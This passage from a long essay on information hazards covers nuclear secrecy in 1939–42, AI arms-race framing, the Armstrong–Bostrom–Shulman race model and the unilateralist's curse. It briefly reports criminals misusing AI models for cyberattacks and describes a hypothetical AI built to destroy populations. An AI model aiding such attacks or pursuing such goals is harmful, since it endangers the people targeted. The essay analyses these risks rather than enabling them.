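Governments can't agree to ban a weapon without mentioning it, so even if the treaty did draw Ishii's attention, that doesn't by itself show that its drafters should have kept quiet. Grunden and Tuovinen judge the protocol a qualified success and think deterrence and technical difficulties may also explain why most states held back. The fair comparison is with a world without the ban, where Ishii might have found the subject anyway and other armies would have had one less reason for restraint.

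### Szilard's secret and Flerov's discovery

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep dangerous nuclear research secret, with mixed results. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews. Szilard began to wonder in 1933 whether a chain reaction could release nuclear energy, and soon feared the possible consequences. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable and scientific secrecy was improper.

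The danger became more concrete in January 1939, when physicists in America learned that uranium atoms could split. Whether a chain reaction could keep going depended on how many neutrons each split released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. In March, after both men had detected neutrons in their experiments, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication.

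Szilard's friends then won the support of physicists in Britain and of other American laboratories. That left Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already published the news that neutrons were released. Joliot's group suspected that the secret was out, partly because of a confused American press report, and feared losing credit and funding to rivals. It also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as it knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. On 7 April it sent off an estimate of between three and four neutrons per split. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

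A single group had defeated the plan by acting on its own more optimistic judgement, a problem that Bostrom and others later called the unilateralist's curse. After the estimate appeared in print, George Thomson warned the British government about the possibilities, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. These approaches led to official research in both countries. Here true information helped persuade scientists who could understand it and whose governments listened to them.

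A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, was more successful. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. That made it suitable as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Columbia persuaded a furious Fermi to withhold the result. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

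Secrecy failed with the general idea of a chain reaction, which physicists in several countries had worked out independently. The physicists had more success keeping secret a number that was hard to measure. In Bostrom's terms, the number was a data hazard and the general idea was an idea hazard. By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was reviewing papers on fission before publication and holding back the sensitive ones.

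Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals no longer carried new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. People often tell this story as proof that silence gives a secret away, but it is harder to show that Flerov changed policy. The New York Review of Books, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, calls the letter's effect unclear. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* adds that Stalin may never have seen it.

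By then the Soviet leadership had better information but had done nothing with it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway explains that in October 1941 a spy passed on a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible within a few years. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. German troops were also advancing on Moscow, and the country had little to spare for a weapon that would take years to build and so could not help stop them.

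Stalin ordered a small atomic project in September 1942 and began a crash programme only after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima, an attack nobody could suspect of being disinformation. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people. Before the bombing, two Soviet physicists had used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of material. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should have published it.

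In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, because Szilard feared that Germany would build one first. But Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt. Holloway recounts that when the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Szilard and his friends were right that a bomb was possible, but wrong to think they were in a close race with Germany.

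Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s he and his colleagues worked urgently to deter a surprise Soviet attack, because secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty. Officials classified the new figure above top secret, which helped the old fear persist.

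Warnings to friendly governments can also do harm, and secrecy can make any error in them harder to correct. Szilard's warning combined a true idea with a false belief about a rival. Only the true idea would count as an information hazard, but the false belief made the warning urgent.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The AI systems that early writers worried about did not exist yet, so their warnings could have been of little immediate use to terrorists. Criminals now have capable AI. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. They used familiar methods, but faster and at lower cost, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

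A warning from experts would have added very little here. Criminals already knew how to break into computers, and companies were advertising AI to everyone as a way to write software. Attackers also did not have to trust an expert's opinion, since they could try a cheap model and see whether it worked. Zawahiri, by contrast, had to read books on germ warfare and then look for a microbiologist. A public warning can shorten a search like that, but it saves less time when an experiment costs so little.

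Silence about AI as a criminal tool in 2005, or even in 2014, therefore probably would not have delayed the attacks of 2026 by much. At best, the first few criminals might have thought of trying it later, and they could then have learned from one another. A long delay would have required slower progress in AI or tighter control over who could use it. Whether the early warnings sped up AI development is a separate question, mainly about companies and investors rather than attackers.

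Withholding details can still delay misuse. A security researcher who finds a serious flaw in widely used software has good reason to tell the developer before publishing it, because the flaw is specific and most attackers don't know about it but could use it immediately if they did. Such a finding is more like Fermi's carbon measurement than like the statement that AI can help hackers.

Biological attacks are a harder case, because al-Qaeda's main difficulty was a lack of expertise, and AI might supply some of it. In the invented example, if AI raised the group's chance of getting its chosen method to work from one in a hundred to one in ten, the same warning would add ten times as much risk. That is a good reason to be careful with specific methods, but a weak reason to avoid the general subject, since official reports already list biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI.

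## The argument that describing AI as a weapon would start a race between states

Unlike al-Qaeda, a government that believes a frightening idea can spend billions on it. In 2013 Tomasik, of the Foundational Research Institute, mentioned AI arms races to a friend, who advised caution. According to Tomasik's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the friend worried that if the idea became too widely known, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time to prepare and to work on Friendly AI.

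The friend's remark fits into one sentence, but the argument behind it needs five premises:

1. Governments do not yet take advanced AI seriously.
2. If they hear people call it a decisive weapon, they will invest in it.
3. The resulting race will leave less time for safety work and reward whoever cuts corners.
4. What the advocates say makes a difference to whether or when this happens.
5. The harm is greater than the good that informed governments could do.

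Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated the premises as independent, should give the whole argument a 33% chance of being right. That could still justify some caution if staying silent did little harm and the race might end in extinction.

### West Point's answer

Tomasik quoted the footnote about West Point to show how a government might react. The footnote comes from a passage in *The Singularity* where Chalmers (2010) discussed "defeaters", his term for obstacles that could stop an intelligence explosion once it was technically possible. A war or an energy shortage could be a defeater, but he thought human reluctance was more likely. People might decide not to build machines smarter than themselves, or might use law, money or force to stop others from building them.

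The cadets and staff did not expect the American government to do this. As Chalmers explained their reasoning, smarter-than-human AI would be risky for the United States even if Americans built it, but the government would see one built by China as far riskier. Shulman (2011), writing with Armstrong, started from this passage.

The footnote is weak evidence about how a state behaves. Cadets and instructors do not set budgets, and declining to ban a technology is very different from starting a crash programme to build it.

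It also fits the friend's argument poorly, because the discussion started from the risks of an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers does not report telling anyone that AI was a weapon. His audience heard that AI might be catastrophic and concluded that it would be worse if a foreign country controlled it. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes a similar complaint about warnings of human extinction, arguing that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for control of it.

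If so, writers could not avoid the problem just by discussing misalignment instead of weapons, because a machine that could overpower humanity by accident also sounds like one that a state could use against an enemy.

### What a government would have to believe

The premise that governments did not take AI seriously in 2013 is more plausible for superintelligence than for AI in general. Tomasik pointed out that DARPA, the American military's research agency, was already paying for a lot of public AI research. Even for superintelligence, the premise had plainly stopped being true by September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

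Tomasik thought that unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, they would not let private AI research go on indefinitely, and that at some point the American military would confiscate the project from Google or Facebook. He allowed that AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, or that developers might hide or move to a country that sheltered them. He also cited Sam Altman, later the chief executive of OpenAI, who expected governments to outspend any private company once they took AI seriously. On this view, publicity would make the race start sooner rather than cause it, which does not answer the friend's worry, since that was about timing.

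Tomasik's first reason for thinking publicity "not too risky" was that the basic idea is hard to contain, since governments and filmgoers know about super-powerful AI. This argument is weaker than it looks because the idea, though already public in 2013, still had little credibility, and advocates were working hard to give it more. A minister who had seen a film about killer robots would not necessarily ask the treasury for money, but a sober book by an Oxford professor might persuade him to.

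Even if the minister comes to believe that AI is a decisive weapon, it doesn't follow that he should race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race towards superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. If the winner gets a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to start a war before it loses the race, and a hurried project may lose control of its AI. They add that the race would undermine liberal democracy.

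They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too, and races only because it expects the other to race. A government in that position needs reassurance about its rival, and hearing more about the dangers could make it more eager to negotiate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The catastrophe hurts a player equally whichever side causes it, so the loss cancels out when the player compares going first with letting its rival go first. Warning these players that AI could kill everyone would therefore not slow them down.

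The two papers differ mainly over whether a state expects its rival to match its restraint. An American pause makes both countries safer if China would pause too, but it may not prevent a disaster if China will build the machine anyway. The West Point audience apparently assumed that a foreign power would go ahead. So the effect of calling AI a weapon depends a good deal on what else the minister hears. The claim that whoever gets AI first will rule the world is worse on its own than with a warning that AI may well destroy whoever builds it in a hurry.

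### Less time

The friend complained that a race would use up time, and later writers have explained how. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Safety researchers learn by studying existing systems, and when developers hurry, researchers have less time to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Fierce competition also gives developers a reason to move people and AI labour from safety work to capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

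Secrecy could also slow the race. Tomasik replied to Bostrom that rivals who kept their ideas about controlling AI secret would also withhold ideas about making it more capable, so he was unsure of the net effect. The point is fair, though rivals who stop sharing may offset the slowdown by spending far more.

Not everybody agrees that a slower approach is safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody is sure what anyone else has. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, lengthening it could do harm. But this argument is mostly about war. It does little to address the fear of an accident, because researchers still need time to prevent one.

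### A leader that can't afford to be careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the claim about cutting corners mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagined several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, *µ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

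A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, but at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is close to the attitude Chalmers described. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

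The maximum capability, *µ*, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on precautions gains them little. If it is close to zero, skimping is almost the only way to win, and no team takes any precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They suggested that teams might reach it gradually, as each one cut its precautions a little in response to the others.

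Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.6, so the leader is ahead by *D* = 0.2. In equilibrium the leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If the enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

This is because the rival would gain nothing by overtaking the leader. The leader's score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the rival can beat it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2. That would give the rival slightly less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1, an expected value of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, an expected value of 0.2.

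If the leader chooses a more careful safety level of 0.5, its score drops to 0.3, and the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth nearly 0.3 to the rival, whereas letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rival would therefore overtake, so the leader can't take the extra precautions without losing the race.

With an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing from the leader's success and will take any chance of winning, however small. The leader has to be fast enough to beat a rival that takes no precautions, which leaves the leader with a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. If the two teams were exactly equal, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain.

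In the model, both teams know the odds and would much prefer a safe AI, but the leader takes a large risk because its rival is close behind.

### Who knows what

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. Teams might know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, not even their own. The last sounds odd, but they thought it described AI research in 2013 fairly well, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but had no idea how hard the problem was. Their formulas give these chances of disaster in three example races:

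| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nobody's capability has to decide based on average outcomes. If it cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, since a success is worth *e* more to a team when it is its own. But the cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. For two fully hostile teams, that gives complete safety when *µ* = 2 but only 0.5 when *µ* = 1, so teams may still cut safety when they know nobody's capability.

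A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer safety precautions the weaker it is. For example, when two teams are fully hostile to each other, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. The strongest team always wins, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader has to take risks if its closest rival is nearly as strong.

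Armstrong and colleagues called the result an information hazard, because the teams would be "better off not knowing". But at lower enmity, as in the middle column, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because a team that knows it is well ahead has no need to take risks.

The dangerous information in the model is about which team is ahead, so this finding doesn't support keeping quiet about AI as a weapon. Every team in the model already knows that the first AI will be enormously powerful and exactly how much risk each precaution removes. A magazine article arguing that AI could win a war would not reveal how advanced China's AI work is.

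Publicity could still increase the risk by bringing more teams into the race or making them more hostile. With *µ* = 2 and public capabilities, adding a third fully hostile team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. If two teams' enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance goes from 23% to 42%. Warnings about accidents might reduce the risk by correcting a team that thinks its AI is safer than it is. The model can't capture that benefit because none of its teams makes this mistake.

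Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology and merging projects. They thought little could probably be done to control what teams know, and noted that secrecy can hinder trust. Probably no one could have carried out much of this programme without telling governments what it was for.

### How far to trust the model

When Armstrong posted the paper on LessWrong under the title *AI arms race*, readers raised several objections. One noted that each team in the model picks a safety level once and keeps it to the end, whereas a real laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their work threatened humanity. The reader saw this as a reason to doubt that learning about your own progress makes things worse. Another pointed out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that it would fit bioengineering or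 a new superweapon as well. Armstrong agreed that it could fit many problems but suspected that it would fit AI more naturally than most.

Later models support the result about information less than the result about corner-cutting. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but learning that they are close can make the race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace. Openness about progress may therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are and whether they can respond to each other.

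Other kinds of work also find pressure to cut corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) places the paper by Armstrong and colleagues in a group of models where firms make a single, final decision and sacrifice safety because they want to finish first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support, as players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. The race was short and artificial, players risked only their own payoffs, and the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards. It is still a little worrying that the pattern appeared in players who fell behind, because in the original model a laggard never builds anything.

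Overall, the third premise holds up well, provided that a race really is on. Much less follows about whether talking would start one.

### Whose words would matter

The friend's argument assumes that a small group of writers could influence the defence policy of great powers. That was a large assumption in 2013, before *Superintelligence* had come out. McGinnis had also already argued in a law review that AI was central to military power. In a philosophy journal, Chalmers had described a "singularity bomb", an AI whose first goal was to destroy the planet or a particular population, and whose second was to create ever more intelligent successors with the same aim until one succeeded. Tomasik took comfort that all his material was "already publicly available somewhere". This is only partly reassuring, since drawing attention to public material can also be a hazard.

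He also said that he had heard only his friend criticise public talk about arms races, and that most analysts of military arms races didn't seem to worry about it. He recognised that this evidence was biased, because people who think a subject is too dangerous to discuss will not discuss it, so a writer hears mainly from people who think otherwise.

Tomasik did take some care. He reminded readers of the unilateralist's curse, the problem that had defeated Szilard's first plan for secrecy. He also checked his own optimism, if only slightly, which is more than most essayists do. When a reader asked why he had publicly posted a question about whether to discuss something publicly, he answered that he had first consulted people in two private conversations and that, on balance, they favoured posting it on LessWrong.

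Other people turned out to have more influence than the advocates. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and technology companies and defence contractors then spread the story. If Washington would have become concerned in 2017 anyway, a stronger warning from the advocates in 2013 could have started the race at most four years earlier.

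The same article reports that after the release of ChatGPT, American policy circles took up the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's phrase from 2014. So the advocates' vocabulary reached the government, but years later, when companies seeking contracts were already urging the government to race.

### Talking as if the race had begun

Talk about a race can do damage even if there isn't one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both the race "narrative" and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They also asked what researchers could do about these risks and looked for alternatives to the race framing that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics, so by early 2018 the worry about framing had spread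 well beyond Tomasik's friend.

The distinction matters because the claim that a rival is racing can defeat a safety law even if no rival is, as long as enough people believe it. In 2024, according to Transformer, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

Describing AI development as an arms race may also create one. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University, warns that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who leads the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, is quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* as arguing that leaders who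 believe they are in a life-or-death race will behave accordingly. Since nobody knows where the finish line is, she argued, the only rule left is not to slow down and not to help anyone else speed up.

In a trust dilemma, each side would hold back as long as it expected the other to, so a false rumour of a race can start a real one. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk would make much less difference, because both sides would race anyway. The claim that race talk is self-fulfilling therefore depends on Katzke and Futerman being roughly right that states face a trust dilemma.

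The supporting evidence is mostly argument and historical analogy. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which argues, according to MINT's *AI in War and by the Military*, that the story of an American–Chinese race to AGI is largely a Western creation and that Chinese public statements put more weight on modernising the economy. Transformer's article reaches similar conclusions but draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent. A government's public statements also may not reflect its secret programmes.

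The Cambridge essays give some reasons to doubt that framing matters so much. Harding accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need does. If jobs, contracts and elections keep a race going, it will not stop because a few philosophers describe AI in gentler terms.

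These critics object mainly to people who announce that the race is on and demand victory, whereas Tomasik warned that a race might come and asked how to prevent it. Officials may not notice this difference, and people may remember a warning about a race but forget that it was meant to encourage coordination. A 2023 essay in TIME argued that describing AI as an arms race strengthens the belief that researchers and investors need to win, even though people can escape such traps by coordinating.

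### What informed governments could do

Tomasik's remaining reasons concerned the good that publicity might do. Governments can't design inspections for a technology or restrict it unless they understand it, so someone has to tell them about AI before they can negotiate a treaty on it. He also thought governments would be more reasonable if they considered the problem decades in advance, because they could see that negotiations had time to work before any country fell far behind. Most research was public in 2013, so a country lost little by waiting. And a concrete scenario makes a better case for global governance than a general appeal for world harmony.

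The point about timing partly counts against the argument of the friend, who wanted governments to stay uninterested for as long as possible. If governments were going to find out eventually, a long silence would mean they found out late, when the leading projects were close to success and a pause could make one of them lose the lead. Tomasik thought a government was more likely to panic at that stage. His argument was strongest when advanced AI was furthest away, but governments were also least likely to listen then.

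Tomasik added that a race between governments might be better than one between private developers, because two states can at least negotiate, whereas coordination among a dozen developers might be impossible. "Racing to the Precipice" allows a rough test of this. With public capabilities and *µ* = 2, two fully hostile states have a 42% chance of disaster, and a dozen equally hostile firms have an 85% chance. But firms may be less hostile to each other than states are. If the firms' enmity is only 0.2, their chance of disaster falls to 43%, about the same as the states'. The comparison therefore depends on how much less hostile firms are, which Tomasik did not estimate.

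He conceded that the world might get both races at once, because government alarm would also encourage private developers to "step on the gas pedal". But governments that recognised the problem might be able to halt private development, which nobody else could do.

Arms-control agreements on AI might do little good. Tomasik himself quoted Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to develop during the agreement's term. McGinnis thought that no international institution could verify a ban on AI weapons. But Tomasik also pointed to the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as more encouraging examples.

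*The IAEA Solution* presents a more recent model, in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning that both countries do better by keeping it, so it requires no goodwill. But when being first is very valuable, the pact works only for some gaps between the two countries. Both also have to understand the dangerous technology's value before they can make such a pact.

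Tomasik suggested that if explicit talk of AI arms races proved too dangerous, people could encourage international cooperation "without explaining why", since there were plenty of other reasons for it. Trade, stronger international institutions and less nationalism would reduce hostility between states, and he noted that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no reason to race. This approach works for building general goodwill but not for arranging inspections, because no government will let foreigners inspect its computer centres without an explanation.

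In the end he tentatively favoured talking. He called his view a "gut feeling", said he was open to persuasion and guessed that the benefits and harms of a wrong decision were roughly the same order of magnitude. Given the premises in 2013, that seems about right. The friend had identified a real danger in races, but gave little reason to think that an essay on a small charity's website would start one.

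## Rules for deciding what to say in public

Tomasik could only guess whether an essay on AI arms races would do harm, and the same was true of anyone else who thought of writing one. Such an essay would appear if just one of them wrongly guessed that it was harmless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why well-meaning people in this position will publish too much, and proposes rules to correct for it.

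### One optimist is enough

Suppose five researchers separately think of the same argument about AI and war, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Its true value is −1, where zero means no effect, but none of them knows this. Each researcher's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate is above zero publishes.

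A researcher makes this mistake only if her error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. If she were the only one with the idea, it would probably stay private. But the chance that all five researchers hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. That chance rises to 82% with ten researchers and 97% with twenty. In general, it is 1 − F(−*V*)^*N*, where *V* is the true value, *N* is the number of researchers and F(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*.

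This is the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards optimism, but the group still publishes too often because the member with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. As a group grows, the average of its estimates tends to get more accurate, but the highest estimate drifts further above the truth. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

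Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

Bostrom and colleagues' example from nuclear physics is less convincing. Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb, and he told nobody until war broke out and he began to fear a German one. They write that he triggered the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. But George Thomson had already alerted the British government after Joliot's group published its results. One person's silence may change very little when other people are about to say the same thing.

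### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They discuss several ways to do this. Applying their model to the five researchers gives the chances below for the harmful argument and for a useful one with a value of +1.

| Rule | Harmful argument appears | Useful argument never appears |
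|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Anyone may publish, but only if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All five share their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone may veto publication | under 0.1% | 58% |

Sharing everything works best in the model but is often impractical. The researchers may not know who else has had the idea. Asking around also spreads it, which can cause the harm they were trying to prevent. And people sometimes still disagree after hearing the same facts.

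A researcher who can't consult anyone can set herself a higher bar for speaking publicly by asking what she would believe if she knew her estimate was the most favourable in the group. Her decision makes a difference only in that case. If good and bad ideas are equally common, the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The table uses 1, which is slightly too low for five. But she has to guess how many others there are and put a number on something like the risk of an arms race. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this may usually be infeasible.

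People can also keep their own opinions and leave the decision to somebody else. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's lean towards publishing, though nobody would then correct that person's errors. Existing institutions are a more realistic choice. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers especially open to misuse. But institutions can be biased, and national rules allow the most optimistic country to decide for the whole world.

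A majority vote corrects individual errors well, but somebody has to choose the voters. If only people able to act can vote, the vote excludes anyone who never acquired the ability to act because they thought the project was a very bad idea. It may also exclude millions of people the result will affect.

A veto can produce the opposite error, keeping a group silent because one person is too pessimistic. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as the same curse in reverse. A small circle that always defers to its most worried member in effect gives each member a veto, and it will stay silent too often. So the paper does not support a general rule of saying less.

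The table's figures depend on people erring independently, which is doubtful for advocates who read one another and wrote papers together. If all five researchers made exactly the same error, the harmful argument would appear 16% of the time. Neither a vote nor a discussion among them would help, and they would learn more from one well-informed person outside the group.

One objection to conformity is that it would have silenced some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who had once feared a Soviet lead in missiles, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues answer that many outsiders might have voted for the leak. They add that people may remember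 successful rebels better than failed ones, and that where people are too deferential for other reasons, the curse may even do some good. The first answer is the best, but it greatly weakens the rule, because a determined leaker can usually imagine voters who would agree with him.

### The thread under Tomasik's essay

When a reader objected to his post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik responded by citing his two private conversations. Another reply in the thread was that a forum post is not "a concerted effort to publicize" such ideas in government circles.

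Tomasik made a similar distinction. He thought more discussion "among ourselves" would do more good than harm. He leaned towards wanting governments to understand the danger too, but wanted "careful consensus" before anyone tried to tell them.

Tomasik's two conversations were a reasonable but small precaution. They couldn't establish broad agreement, and the people he consulted may well have shared his assumptions. The distinction between a forum and a campaign is sensible, because a minister was much less likely to come across a LessWrong post than a lobbyist's briefing. But anybody could read the post, so Tomasik had no way to limit the discussion to its intended readers.

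His readers disagreed about what discretion required. One suggested that if governments were failing to notice AI, "we should probably encourage it." Another was uneasy because nobody can warn of AI's dangers without "bragging of their power". A third disliked the nuclear war scenarios Miller had posted from his book, saying it was hard enough to get people to take AI seriously without "wild apocalyptic fantasies". This is also a reason to avoid talking about AI and war, but it comes from a fear of looking ridiculous, not of starting a race.

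Tomasik's fallback of promoting international cooperation without mentioning AI would not have required anyone to lie. But he wrote the essay partly for people deciding which charities to support, and he acknowledged that world peace already had many supporters and so was not an obvious place to look for neglected opportunities. He thought AI made the cause more important. A donor who heard only the ordinary arguments for cooperation would have missed the reason that had persuaded the adviser. That omission seems harmless if the advice is to favour free trade, but less so if the donor gives up a large sum because of it.

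Tomasik also weakened the fallback by publishing it, because an official who found the essay would learn the plan and the hidden reason together.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

Discretion about strategy means not saying why something matters or what might follow from it, while secrecy about technical results means withholding the work itself, such as a theorem or a design. Secrecy is more likely to work for a technical result because it can be as hard to rediscover as Fermi's measurement of carbon.

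In 2018, MIRI adopted a formal policy of making most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", which Soares (2018) announced in *2018 update our new research directions*. Technical results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely post their papers publicly online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

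MIRI was already cautious about publishing before it adopted the policy. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved, and Salamon said it involved no practical engineering at all. MIRI had taken similar care over a theory of rational choice, which she considered an even more extreme case.

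Soares, who ran MIRI, worried that research meant to make AI safe might also make it more capable. MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts such as "optimization" until people could think about them coherently. He hoped the results would resemble interval arithmetic, which uses an upper and a lower bound for each number so that rounding errors can't mislead anyone. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish similar ideas as widely as possible.

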